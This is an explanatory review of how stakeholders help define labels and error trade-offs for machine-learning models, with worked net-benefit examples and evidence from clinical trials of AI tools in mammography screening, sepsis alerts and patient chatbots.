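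The researchers turned the answers into five to ten yes-or-no criteria per object. For example, a guide cane, which blind people use to detect obstacles, must have white sections and a tip at the bottom, and must not have a curved handle or candy-cane stripes. A picture counts as appropriate only if it meets every criterion.

Participants had some preferences that a reference photograph could not have revealed. Braille notetakers, electronic devices for writing and reading braille, are sold with either a braille or an ordinary keyboard. Blind participants consistently preferred pictures with a braille keyboard, partly because this fitted their campaign for more public spending on accessible technology.

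The criteria gave the same answer as the majority of participants for over 80% of the workshop pictures. The researchers had written the criteria from discussions of those same pictures, so this is weaker evidence than it would be for new pictures. Participants disagreed with each other on 33% of the pictures. The researchers left out criteria that participants strongly disagreed about, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour the dominant view within a community.

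They also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write criteria for the same objects. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which a blind person can't use. Its criteria for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, were much closer to the participants'.

Finally, the researchers tested whether GPT-4o could apply the participants' criteria to new pictures. One researcher and the model each judged 50 pictures of every object.

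| Object | Researcher approved | Model approved | Overall agreement | Agreement on pictures the researcher approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 84% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 65% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 22% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 76% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 87% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | None approved |

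Overall agreement looks fairly good mainly because most of the pictures were bad and the model correctly rejected many of them. The model was good at checking whether a cane was white (98% agreement) but poor at checking whether dots formed valid braille (39%). A careful definition can therefore lose much of its value when software applies it. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator would still need to check each criterion separately.

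Members of the research team belonged to the three communities and chose the objects, but the participants attended one workshop and had no control over what happened to their answers. Johnson and colleagues call this consultation. In a project led by the affected people, they would decide what to measure, including whether red tape matters.

### Revising the question with a working model

Experts in a field often see a model only after the developers have finished it, when changing the label takes a lot of work. *Tempo* (Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets data scientists change the label, the patients or the timing of a prediction with a short line of code and quickly train a rough model. Experts can then see which groups of people have a high predicted risk and say whether the predictions would be useful.

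One model predicted whether intensive care patients with sepsis would need blood pressure-raising drugs in the next eight hours. A data analyst noticed that the patients at highest risk had all received these drugs before. Their doctors already knew that, so the analyst removed anyone who had received them in the previous eight hours.

Another model used the records of 7,537 people who had received nursing or therapy at home after a hospital visit. It predicted whether they would return to hospital within 30 days, and its AUROC was only 0.585. Both pharmacy experts who reviewed the model thought such returns were worth predicting, because hospitals try to avoid them. But one said that a model relying on heart failure, kidney disease and cancer would surprise nobody, and suggested looking at preventable returns, such as those of patients who had not taken their medicines. The team tried a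 model for kidney patients alone, but only 1,849 people qualified and the AUROC fell to 0.51.

The other expert, a clinical pharmacist, asked what the prediction was for. It could identify patients who needed extra teaching before going home, or those who should go to a nursing facility instead, although insurers often decide that. The team rewrote the task to compare the two destinations, but never found a version that worked.

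Finding this out early is useful, and the experts asked the questions that the language models in the coding experiment could not. But the evidence comes from three case studies without a comparison group, and Sivaraman and colleagues did most of the modelling themselves. No patients took part. A fast tool that displays accuracy might also encourage people to drift towards labels that are easy to predict, as Guo and colleagues found among students, but the case studies did not test for this.

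### Criteria that change during rating

People often discover what they want only when they see something they dislike. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes EvalGen, a tool for developers who need automatic checks on a language model's answers. The tool suggests criteria. The developer edits them and marks a sample of answers as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

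In one study, nine developers needed criteria to grade answers, but grading led them to add criteria or reinterpret the ones they had. The researchers call this *criteria drift*. The later criteria may well be better, so the drift isn't a sign of carelessness. But a developer who labels 100 answers and changes her criteria at the fiftieth has applied two definitions of the target, and a single agreement score mixes them.

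Drift also means that whoever picks the examples influences the definition. People who see only terrible pictures of a cane may never mention the shape of its handle. Johnson and colleagues dealt with this by grouping similar-looking pictures, choosing some from each group, and adding photographs near the boundary of what people might accept. A team can also let its criteria change on one set of cases, then freeze them, relabel the earlier cases, and test them on new ones. The same applies to rubrics that experts write, such as the physicians' criteria in HealthBench.

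### One label, from interview to score

Suppose a clinic wants a model to find "patients who need more help" for its care programme. In interviews, a patient with heart failure says she dreads the day she can't wash or dress herself, and a nurse says she wants to reach people before they stop coping. The team then defines patients as needing more help if, without the programme, they are likely to become unable to manage at home within six months.

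To turn this into a label, the team asks patients who are not in the programme, at the start and after six months, whether they manage five tasks: washing, dressing, cooking, taking medicines and moving around the home. The first rule labels a patient "yes" if she has stopped managing at least one task. The team then writes short descriptions of ten past patients and asks a group of patients and a group of clinicians which of the ten needed more help. All the cases and answers are invented.

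| What happened in six months | Patients | Clinicians | First rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell and can no longer wash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can no longer manage new tablets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manages because her daughter left her job to help | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emergency admission after medicine ran out, then recovered | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advanced dementia, moved to a nursing home | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
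| Manages every task but is lonely and frightened | Yes | No | No | No |
| Feels well, but blood tests are getting worse | No | Yes | No | No |
| Planned hip replacement, now walks better | No | No | No | No |
| Stable diabetes | No | No | No | No |
| Flu, recovered at home | No | No | No | No |

The first rule matches the patients' judgments on seven cases and the clinicians' on six. Two of its mistakes are easy to fix because both groups object to them. The team changes the question to whether patients manage *without another person's help* and adds unplanned hospital stays to the rule. The revised rule matches the patients' judgments on nine cases and the clinicians' on eight.

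No rule can satisfy both groups on the other three disputed cases. The patients and clinicians disagree about whether someone needs "more help" if the programme can't provide it, whether to count fear, and whether to count a risk the patient doesn't feel. Better data would not settle these disagreements, because they are about the target itself. The team could discuss them further, or keep two labels and report the model's score against each. A manager could then see whether the choice of label affects the score. If a model does well on the patients' label and badly on the clinicians', the manager has to decide whose definition the programme should follow.

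Ten cases are enough to find misunderstandings but not to estimate how good a rule is. With nine matches out of ten, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The team also revised the rule to fit these ten cases, so a fair test needs new ones. The team has to send out questionnaires too, because insurance claims don't record whether a patient can dress herself. If it can't afford to survey everyone, it could survey a sample and check how closely an existing record, such as emergency visits, correlates with the answers.

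### Recording who chose the label

Publishing several scores works when there are two or three serious definitions. With ten, few readers would look at every score, and a developer could advertise the most flattering one. A clinic also has to act on one list of patients, so it will have to use somebody's definition.

Under one of the STANDING Together recommendations, the makers of a health dataset should state who decided which labels to include, what they called them and how they generated them. They should also point out labels at high risk of bias, such as proxy labels and labels that depend on individual discretion, and describe any attempt to reduce the bias. Under other items, they should report the role of patients and the public, and any difference between a dataset's original purpose and its new use.

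For the clinic's label, the entry might name the patients and clinicians who took part, give both versions of the rule, and list the three cases the groups disagreed on. A hospital that later bought the model could then see from the entry that it ignores worsening blood tests. If the entry recorded only the final rule, the hospital would have to find this out on its own, as the radiology managers did in their pilots.

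Thorough documentation doesn't improve a poorly chosen label. Alderman and colleagues intend the recommendations to prompt questions, not to serve as a checklist. They tested whether people agreed with the recommendations, but not whether datasets that follow them lead to better models.

### Better labels or more satisfied participants

Researchers could test whether elicitation improves labels by giving several teams the same goal and data and randomly assigning half of them to work with stakeholders. Other stakeholders would then judge the teams' rules on new cases, without knowing which team had written which rule. Guo and colleagues' experiment with students had a similar structure, but it tested software recommendations. None of the elicitation studies made this comparison, so the evidence that any of these methods produces better labels is weak.

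The evidence is strongest for correcting factual mistakes. Johnson and colleagues' participants knew from experience that a device for blind people doesn't need a screen, and nearly everyone would agree that a rubric is better without requiring one. Where people disagree about values, whether a change is an improvement depends on whose definition is used. For example, a label can move closer to what patients mean and further from what clinicians mean, and a study that measures only the participants' satisfaction would not detect this.

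The work involved also affects which method makes sense. Johnson and colleagues needed workshops for six objects, while a company with a general image model would have to cover thousands of communities. The researchers suggest showing people a draft from a language model first, and holding full workshops only where the draft is badly wrong. A clinic that wants one label for one programme can instead ask ten of its own patients.

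## Ways to find out which errors stakeholders mind most

Once the clinic has settled on a label for "needs more help", it still has to choose between models that make different mistakes. One model may miss fewer patients who need help, while another sends nurses to fewer patients who don't. Any single score that ranks the two assumes an *exchange rate*, which is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one missed case.

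### The exchange rate inside accuracy

Accuracy counts a false positive and a false negative as equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) expresses this by weighting each false positive by $c$ and each false negative by $1-c$. Accuracy ranks models in the same order as their total weighted error does when $c$ is one half.

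Flores and colleagues used a language model to go through 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric at the two general conferences, at over 50%, while AUROC was the most common at the health conference.

The AUROC also has an exchange rate, though it is harder to see. If a model's risks are well calibrated, its AUROC reflects an average cost over many exchange rates, weighted according to the model's predictions. Two models compared by AUROC may therefore be judged by different exchange rates, neither of which came from a doctor or a patient. Some developers instead pick the cut-off that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues point out that this implicitly sets the cut-off at the share of people who have the condition, regardless of the consequences of a mistake.

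### Net benefit

Net benefit states the exchange rate openly. It starts from a question that a patient or doctor can answer: how high would the risk have to be before you would just accept the test or treatment? Call that risk $t$. Let $B$ be the gain from acting on someone who is ill, and $H$ the harm from acting on someone who is not. At a risk of exactly $t$, the expected gain and harm balance:

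$$tB = (1-t)H, \qquad \frac{H}{B} = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

If a true positive counts as 1, a false positive therefore costs $t/(1-t)$. For $n$ people,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

*Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. At this threshold $t$, $t/(1-t)$ is 0.25, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

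Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. Model A flags 80 of them, along with 200 healthy patients. Model B flags 60 of them, along with 50 healthy patients. Model A correctly classifies 80 ill and 700 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 78%. Model B correctly classifies 60 ill and 850 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 91%. At $t$ = 10%, each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a true positive, so model A's net benefit is 0.080 − 0.200/9 = 0.058. The table repeats the calculation for other values of $t$ and for a policy of flagging everybody.

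| Risk at which a person would just accept action | Model A | Model B | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.030 | 0.048 | −0.125 |
| 50% | −0.120 | 0.010 | −0.800 |

Model A is better at 10% and model B at 20%. The models rank in the same order in the bottom row as they do by accuracy, because each figure there is the accuracy minus 0.9, the share of healthy patients. Choosing a model by accuracy therefore suits someone who would accept treatment only if the chance of illness were at least 50%.

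*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that a difference of 0.01 is equivalent to correctly identifying one more patient per 100 people, with no extra false alarms. Model A's lead at 10% is only about a third of that.

The clinic needs only a rough value of $t$. Model A finds 20 more ill patients but raises 150 more false alarms, or 7.5 for each extra patient found. Anyone who would accept more than 7.5 false alarms to find one more ill patient should choose model A, which corresponds to any $t$ below about 11.8%.

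These two models give fixed yes-or-no answers, but a model that predicts risks would flag fewer people as $t$ rose. Researchers therefore usually recalculate the flags at each value and plot the result as a *decision curve*. They add lines for treating everyone and treating no one, because a model that can't beat both isn't useful for the decision.

Exchange rates matter less when the number of places is fixed, as in many care programmes. If two models each fill 100 places, the one that finds more suitable patients also has fewer false positives, so it is better at any exchange rate. Flores and colleagues show that precision among the patients chosen then ranks models in the same order as net benefit. The clinic's view of errors still matters when deciding how many places to pay for.

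### Finding the weights by comparison

Many people would struggle to name their $t$. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) proposes inferring it from simpler questions. The method, *metric elicitation*, shows a person the results of two classifiers and asks which she prefers. It uses comparisons because people are often inaccurate when they rate things on an absolute scale.

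The method treats each classifier as a point whose coordinates are its shares of true positives and true negatives. In the simplest version, the person's unknown metric is

$$\phi = (1-a)\,TP + a\,TN,$$

where $a$ is between 0 and 1. This ranks classifiers exactly as net benefit does at $t = a$. If a model predicts risks correctly, the best classifier for this person flags everyone whose risk is at least $a$, so finding her favourite cut-off also reveals her weights.

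The search goes as follows.

1. Start with all cut-offs from 0 to 100%, and mark five evenly spaced ones: 0, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.
2. Show the person the results at each pair of neighbouring cut-offs, and ask which she prefers. This takes four questions.
3. Keep the half of the range that must contain her favourite. If she prefers 25% to both 0 and 50%, for example, keep 0 to 50%.
4. Mark five cut-offs in the remaining range and repeat until it is narrow enough, then take the midpoint.

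It takes five rounds, or 20 questions, to narrow the range to less than 5 percentage points. Each further round of four questions halves the range again. In general, the number of questions grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the width at which the search stops. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate of growth.

The proof assumes that the person has a stable metric that depends only on the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, not on who the mistakes affect. It also assumes that she likes the results less the further she moves from her favourite cut-off in either direction, and that the model estimates risks well. The error in the weights stays within a known limit even if she gives wrong answers when two classifiers seem almost equally good to her.

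Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method on simulated people whose weights the researchers had chosen, and on artificial data it recovered those weights to within about 0.01. They also extended it to metrics that are ratios, such as the F-measure, which combines precision and sensitivity. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) describes later versions that cover more than two classes and fairness between groups. Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) added money and delays in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, but again tested the method only on synthetic data.

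### The method with ten people

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, report what they believe was the first trial with real people. Ten participants aged 25 to 28 compared classifiers for diagnosing breast cancer. A flow chart and a bar chart showed what would happen to 100 patients under each classifier. After the search finished, participants made 15 more comparisons, chosen at random, without being told these were a test.

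| Participants | Weight on true positives | Implied cost of a missed cancer, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.969 | About 31 |
| 6 | 0.859 or 0.875 | 6 to 7 |
| 2 | 0.641 or 0.672 | About 2 |

The recovered weights predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's answers to the extra questions, and at least 87% for nine of the ten. Ali and colleagues caution that they had no other method for comparison. Some random pairs may also have been so unequal that almost any weights would have predicted the same choice.

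The figure of 31 is much less certain than it looks, because the search stopped at a range of about 3 percentage points. For these two people, the range was 1.6% to 4.7%, which corresponds to between 63 and 20 false alarms per missed cancer. For rare and serious conditions, where sensible cut-offs are low, it would be better to search in steps of the exchange rate than in percentage points.

In interviews afterwards, every participant said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They found the comparisons easier. They also wanted to see the share of cancers each classifier found and a description of each mistake's financial and emotional effects on a patient. After a few rounds, they tended to look only at the flow chart. Ali and colleagues recommend showing only the flow chart, and asking people to guess their exchange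 rate so that later studies have something to compare the method with.

None of the ten participants claimed more than some knowledge of healthcare. The study shows that people can complete the task, but an oncologist or a woman awaiting a biopsy might answer quite differently.

### Asking patients and clinicians directly

Health economists have long used a related method, the *discrete choice experiment*, in which people choose between options that differ in a few stated ways. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) used one to study bowel cancer screening with CT scans, analysing the choices of 72 patients and 50 professionals, including surgeons, nurses and radiographers.

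Participants chose between a standard scan and an enhanced one that would find one more cancer per 5,000 people. The number of false positives from the enhanced scan rose from question to question, and each one meant an unnecessary colonoscopy. Participants also answered similar questions about polyps, growths that can turn into cancer.

| | Patients (median) | Professionals (median) |
|---|---|---|
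| Extra false positives accepted per extra cancer found | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| Extra false positives accepted per extra person with polyps found | 22 | 6 |

Both groups' ratios were far from one to one. The patients' figure for cancer was the highest on offer, so many patients might have accepted a higher one. Participants had learned that a colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about 1 in 500 people. At that rate, 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies per extra cancer found would cause eight or nine perforations.

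The difference between the groups could change policy. If colonoscopy found every cancer, giving everyone a colonoscopy instead of the standard scan would mean about 3,160 extra unnecessary colonoscopies for each extra cancer found. This is acceptable at the patients' exchange rate but not at the professionals'.

In a more recent British survey, *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026), 1,018 people chose between no screening and two programmes that screened for an unnamed cancer. They were told how many cancers and deaths each programme would prevent, and how many false positives, false negatives and *overdiagnoses* (diagnoses of cancers that would never have made the person ill) it would produce. The weights estimated from their choices imply that they considered one false negative as bad as about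 11 false positives, and one death as bad as roughly 140 false positives.

About two-thirds of participants belonged to a group that mostly chose screening whatever the numbers. The model predicts that they would usually choose a programme that only did harm over no screening at all. Around a quarter weighed benefits against harms, so an average over both groups describes neither very well.

Asking experts to set costs from scratch has its own risks. *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (Yu, Dippel and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that selects heart failure patients for home care by predicting who will die within a year. Clinicians on the project agreed on a table of costs from −1 to 1, where negative numbers are benefits. For quality of life, home care counted as −1.0 for anyone who received it. Wrongly giving it to a patient who would survive added 0.5, and wrongly withholding it from a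 dying patient counted as 1.0.

Yu and colleagues rightly include the effects of treatment as well as of mistakes, but taken literally, their figures imply that everybody should get home care, in which case the clinic wouldn't need a model. A surviving patient has a total of −0.5 with home care and 0 without it, so even the "mistake" makes her better off. The table for healthcare costs has the same pattern. Yu and colleagues offer the figures only as an example, and clinicians who saw this consequence would probably want to revise them. Users should therefore work out which decisions a set of figures favors before relying on it.

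### Mistakes that people notice

*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022) tested whether users' impressions of a model's accuracy depend on the kind of mistakes it makes. Participants read 30 sentences by people who wanted to buy a laptop or a jacket, each labelled with one of the two products by a fictitious classifier. Ten sentences were easy to classify ("it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too"), ten were difficult, and ten were impossible ("I am going to buy a new cheap one").

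Three versions of the classifier each made eight mistakes, so all three were 73% accurate. Each group of 45 people saw one version and then estimated how often it had been right.

| Where the mistakes were | Measured accuracy | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 73% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 73% | 78% |

Some participants said they agreed with the classifier when in doubt. People who saw the third version accepted 67% of its answers on the impossible sentences, although only two of the ten answers were correct.

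Evidence about which mistakes people notice may not show which ones they would mind. A wrong answer about a jacket does no harm, but in a clinic, a mistake on a difficult scan could do the most harm because the doctor has no reason to question it. A developer who wants users to trust a model might remove the obvious mistakes first, which would improve the model's reputation more than its accuracy.

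Papenmeier and colleagues also cite a study of software that found meeting requests in emails and added them to a calendar. Users rated a version that avoided missing meetings as more accurate than one that avoided false alarms. Other researchers had argued that users generally mind false alarms more, so the preferred balance probably depends on how much trouble each mistake causes.

### Answers that change with the question

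All these methods assume that people already have an exchange rate between errors, but the surveys suggest that many people partly construct one as they answer. When Boone and colleagues' participants accepted even the worst specificity on offer, the software showed them extra slides about the possible harms. About a third of those who had refused to trade one kind of error for the other then agreed to.

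How the question is asked matters at least as much. The British survey's rate of 11 false positives per false negative is more than a hundred times lower than the professionals' rate in the bowel cancer study. A likely reason is that Dennison and colleagues listed deaths separately, so a false negative mainly meant false reassurance and delay. In the earlier study, the value of finding one more cancer included the chance of saving a life. The numbers offered to respondents also differed greatly. A developer who took an exchange rate from one study without reading the questions could easily choose an absurd cut-off.

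People may also not understand what they are choosing. Between 63% and 80% of Dennison and colleagues' participants, depending on the sample, found the task difficult. The survey began with three true-or-false questions to check understanding, but the researchers removed them after the first 259 responses because the questions were intimidating and led some people to drop out. The survey's predictions also matched behaviour poorly. They put uptake of a programme like breast screening at 9% to 50%, whereas about 70% of those invited in England attend, though real decisions involve much more than the numbers in the survey.

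This is a good reason to distrust a precise exchange rate, but it doesn't justify returning to accuracy, which uses a one-to-one rate that nobody in Ali and colleagues' study preferred. A rough answer is often enough. To choose between models A and B, the clinic only needs to know whether people would accept more or fewer than 7.5 false alarms per extra patient found. It can ask in two or three different ways and see whether the answer changes.

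An evaluator can also keep every set of weights that fits a person's answers. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tried this with 80 people who had compared language models' responses on several qualities. The elicited weights settled just 110 more of the 4,847 cases than a rule that accepted a response only if it was at least as good on every quality. The paper warns that such decisions still need checking against people's actual preferences.

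### People with different stakes

Even if each person's answers were perfectly stable, they would differ from other people's. Van Calster and colleagues note that the right weights may vary with the patient's characteristics and preferences, the healthcare system and the clinician. If a model gives well-calibrated risks, a doctor can tell each patient her risk and let her apply her own threshold. This works for a decision about a biopsy, but a hospital alarm needs one setting for everyone on the ward.

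Averaging people's answers is a poor way to find that setting. Suppose half the people affected by models A and B have a threshold of 10% and half have 20%. Model B is better at the average of 15%, so averaging selects the model that only the second group prefers. A decision curve would show the manager that the groups disagree and the threshold at which the preferred model changes.

Flores and colleagues propose a single score for cases where nobody knows the exact threshold. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risks and outcomes, amounts to an average loss over all values of $c$ from 0 to 1. Medical statisticians have objected that this includes trade-offs between errors that no clinician would consider. The new version averages only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. It is useful for choosing a model before anyone has set the threshold, but like an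 average threshold, it can hide a conflict between groups.

People in a group that looks uniform can also have different priorities. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, asked 837 American online workers to make 20 choices, each between two imaginary job-matching models. From these choices, they estimated how much each person valued seven metrics, including accuracy, sensitivity and measures of fairness between Black and White applicants. They then sorted the participants into five groups with different priorities. The number five deserves little weight, because a clustering method will divide almost any set of people into groups, and 20 choices are few for estimating seven overlapping preferences. Also, 89% of participants were White and all had jobs, so the study provides little evidence about the applicants whom errors could harm most.

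Boone and colleagues ask whose weights an evaluation should use. Clinicians understand the tests better, but patients undergo them and society pays for them. In the bowel cancer study, the professionals may have given a lower figure because they understood the tests better, or because the cancer would not be theirs. Measuring both groups' preferences more precisely would not settle which group should decide.

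### Weights on a wrong label

Every method in this section assumes the labels are correct when it counts false positives and false negatives. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (Raehse, Schlapbach and Chopard, 2026) recommends choosing metrics according to how serious each type of error is relative to the others. It also acknowledges that its labels record when doctors stopped or changed a child's antibiotics, not when it was appropriate to do so. If a model flags a child who could safely have stopped antibiotics but whose doctors continued them, the prediction counts as a false positive. Giving false positives a different weight changes the size of the penalty, but the model is still penalised for a correct prediction.

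In the earlier example of missed diagnoses, one model copied the doctors' records and the other found everyone who was ill, including 60 people the doctors had missed. When net benefit is calculated from the records, those 60 count as false alarms, so the copying model scores higher at every threshold above zero. The other model scores higher at every threshold if net benefit is calculated from who was actually ill.

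## Trials that test whether accurate models bring the result people wanted

Net benefit counts every true positive as a gain, on the assumption that somebody will act on the prediction and that acting will help. A trial tests that assumption. Researchers give the model to some doctors, schools or patients and not to others, preferably at random, and compare what happens. If $H$ is an outcome that stakeholders care about, such as survival or graduation, the trial estimates

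$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{model in use}] - \mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{usual practice}].$$

The formula contains no labels or predictions, so a model's accuracy affects the result only if it changes the outcome. Successful help can even make a model look less accurate. Suppose a model flags 100 pupils, 30 of whom would drop out without help. If tutoring keeps 20 of the 30 in school, only 10 drop out, and the model's precision against the records falls from 30% to 10%.

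### Medical chatbots and the public

A language model can do well on written medical cases and still not help the people who consult it. An updated version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (Du, Paluch and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2026 trial by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public. Participants read ten medical scenarios and had to work out what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The three language models performed strongly by themselves, but people who used them chose the right kind of care no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions.

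Participants often gave the models incomplete information and had difficulty using their suggestions. A test of the model alone avoids both problems, because the relevant symptoms are already written down and nobody has to act on the answer. Knowing which symptoms to mention can be hard. In Du and colleagues' own case study, a patient with neck pain got only general advice from GPT-4 until a doctor sitting beside the patient suggested which ones to include. Even medical training may not be enough to benefit from a model. In another trial they cite, access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well alone.

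The scenarios were invented, so the trial can't show what people would do about their own symptoms. Two newer trials involved real appointments. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, all at Google, 2026) randomly assigned people to a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that guided them in preparing for a doctor's visit, or to the same model with minimal instructions. Afterwards, 74% of the first group felt prepared, compared with 57% of the second. Clinicians also rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive.

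The patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. Tan and colleagues conclude that the two measure different things, which is plausible, but they tested only for correlations stronger than 0.30, and most ratings were high, which leaves little variation to correlate. The study also provides little evidence about the appointments themselves, because only 59 people reported back after seeing a clinician and there was no comparison group without a chatbot.

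The other trial found effects that nobody would have predicted from a model's accuracy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly offered patients at a Chinese hospital a chatbot before their visits. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it discussed medicines, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Across 11,666 visits, the offer reduced the share ending in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, so the effect on users was probably several times larger.

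Whether this is an improvement depends on the target. A health official worried about unnecessary antibiotics might be pleased, but patients with access reported lower satisfaction. Few patients answered the survey, and the estimates are imprecise. Chen and colleagues don't judge whether patients were better off overall. Both trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't establish how well people do with models available at the end of 2026.

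### Cancers found and cancers missed

Breast cancer screening has some of the best trial evidence for AI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, according to Lund University. Researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to this method or to standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

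The trial also counted *interval cancers*, because finding more cancers does not by itself show that screening has improved. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table combines figures from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) and the clinical reference service epocrates.

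| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | About 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading did not meaningfully increase interval cancers, and it succeeded. The 12% reduction was not statistically significant, so ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result by saying that the method "reduces" later diagnoses by that amount.

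For every 10,000 women, AI-supported reading found 14 more cancers at screening, but only about two fewer appeared before the next screening. The other 12 or so might have been found at that screening or years later, or might be overdiagnoses. A pathologist would call all of them cancer, but diagnosis adds years of life for a woman whose tumour would have killed her and brings only treatment and worry to a woman whose tumour would never have grown.

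The position paper says most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and cites this as a sign of real benefit. This is encouraging, since invasive cancers are the ones that can spread, but it doesn't show how many of these tumours would have done so.

Sensitivity can't settle the question because overdiagnosis also raises sensitivity, which is calculated here by counting interval cancers as the missed cases. If all the extra cancers had been harmless and the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen from about 74% to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. Later screening rounds would be more informative. If the software mostly brought diagnoses forward, the standard group's total should catch up over time, as long as those women continue to have standard screening. Deaths from breast cancer would be even closer to what patients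 care about, but they take many years to count.

### Sepsis alerts and survival

Most research on sepsis alerts measures only their accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies, of which only three measured what happened after a hospital started using the alert.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. An alert in the patient's record, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In the four weeks after arrival, the median number of days alive and out of hospital rose from 22.5 to 24.1, which patients would probably agree they wanted. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the prediction, because the pharmacist could get the drug to the patient.

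A more accurate alert doesn't guarantee a larger effect. The same review describes a trial in Thailand of a model with an AUROC of 0.93. The share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Staff were already quick, so even a very accurate alert could not save much time.

The best-known result comes from TREWS, an alert system that monitored 590,736 patients in five American hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. All the patients in this comparison had an alert, and response times were not randomized. Doctors may respond sooner to patients with obvious symptoms, or when the ward is quiet and all care is better, so the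 alert may not account for the whole difference.

Studies that compare patients before and after a hospital introduces an alert can also show a lower death rate when no fewer people die, because the alert may lead doctors to diagnose milder cases. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) used this before-and-after design with 6,217 septic patients in San Diego. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die, and that a new alert then leads doctors to diagnose 25 more patients with milder sepsis, all of whom survive. The death rate falls from 20% to 16%, but 20 people still die. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting deaths among everyone who arrives, whether or not a doctor diagnoses sepsis.

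Across the literature, accuracy and benefit do seem to be somewhat correlated. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* pooled 36 studies and found a 44% lower risk of death with machine learning alerts and a 27% lower risk with alerts that follow simple rules. But the ranges of uncertainty overlap, the two kinds of alert were mostly in different hospitals, and only six of the studies were randomised. The apparent benefit was smallest in intensive care, where it may have been due to chance. Staff there already watch patients closely, so they probably learn less from an alert.

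### Dropout predictions in Wisconsin

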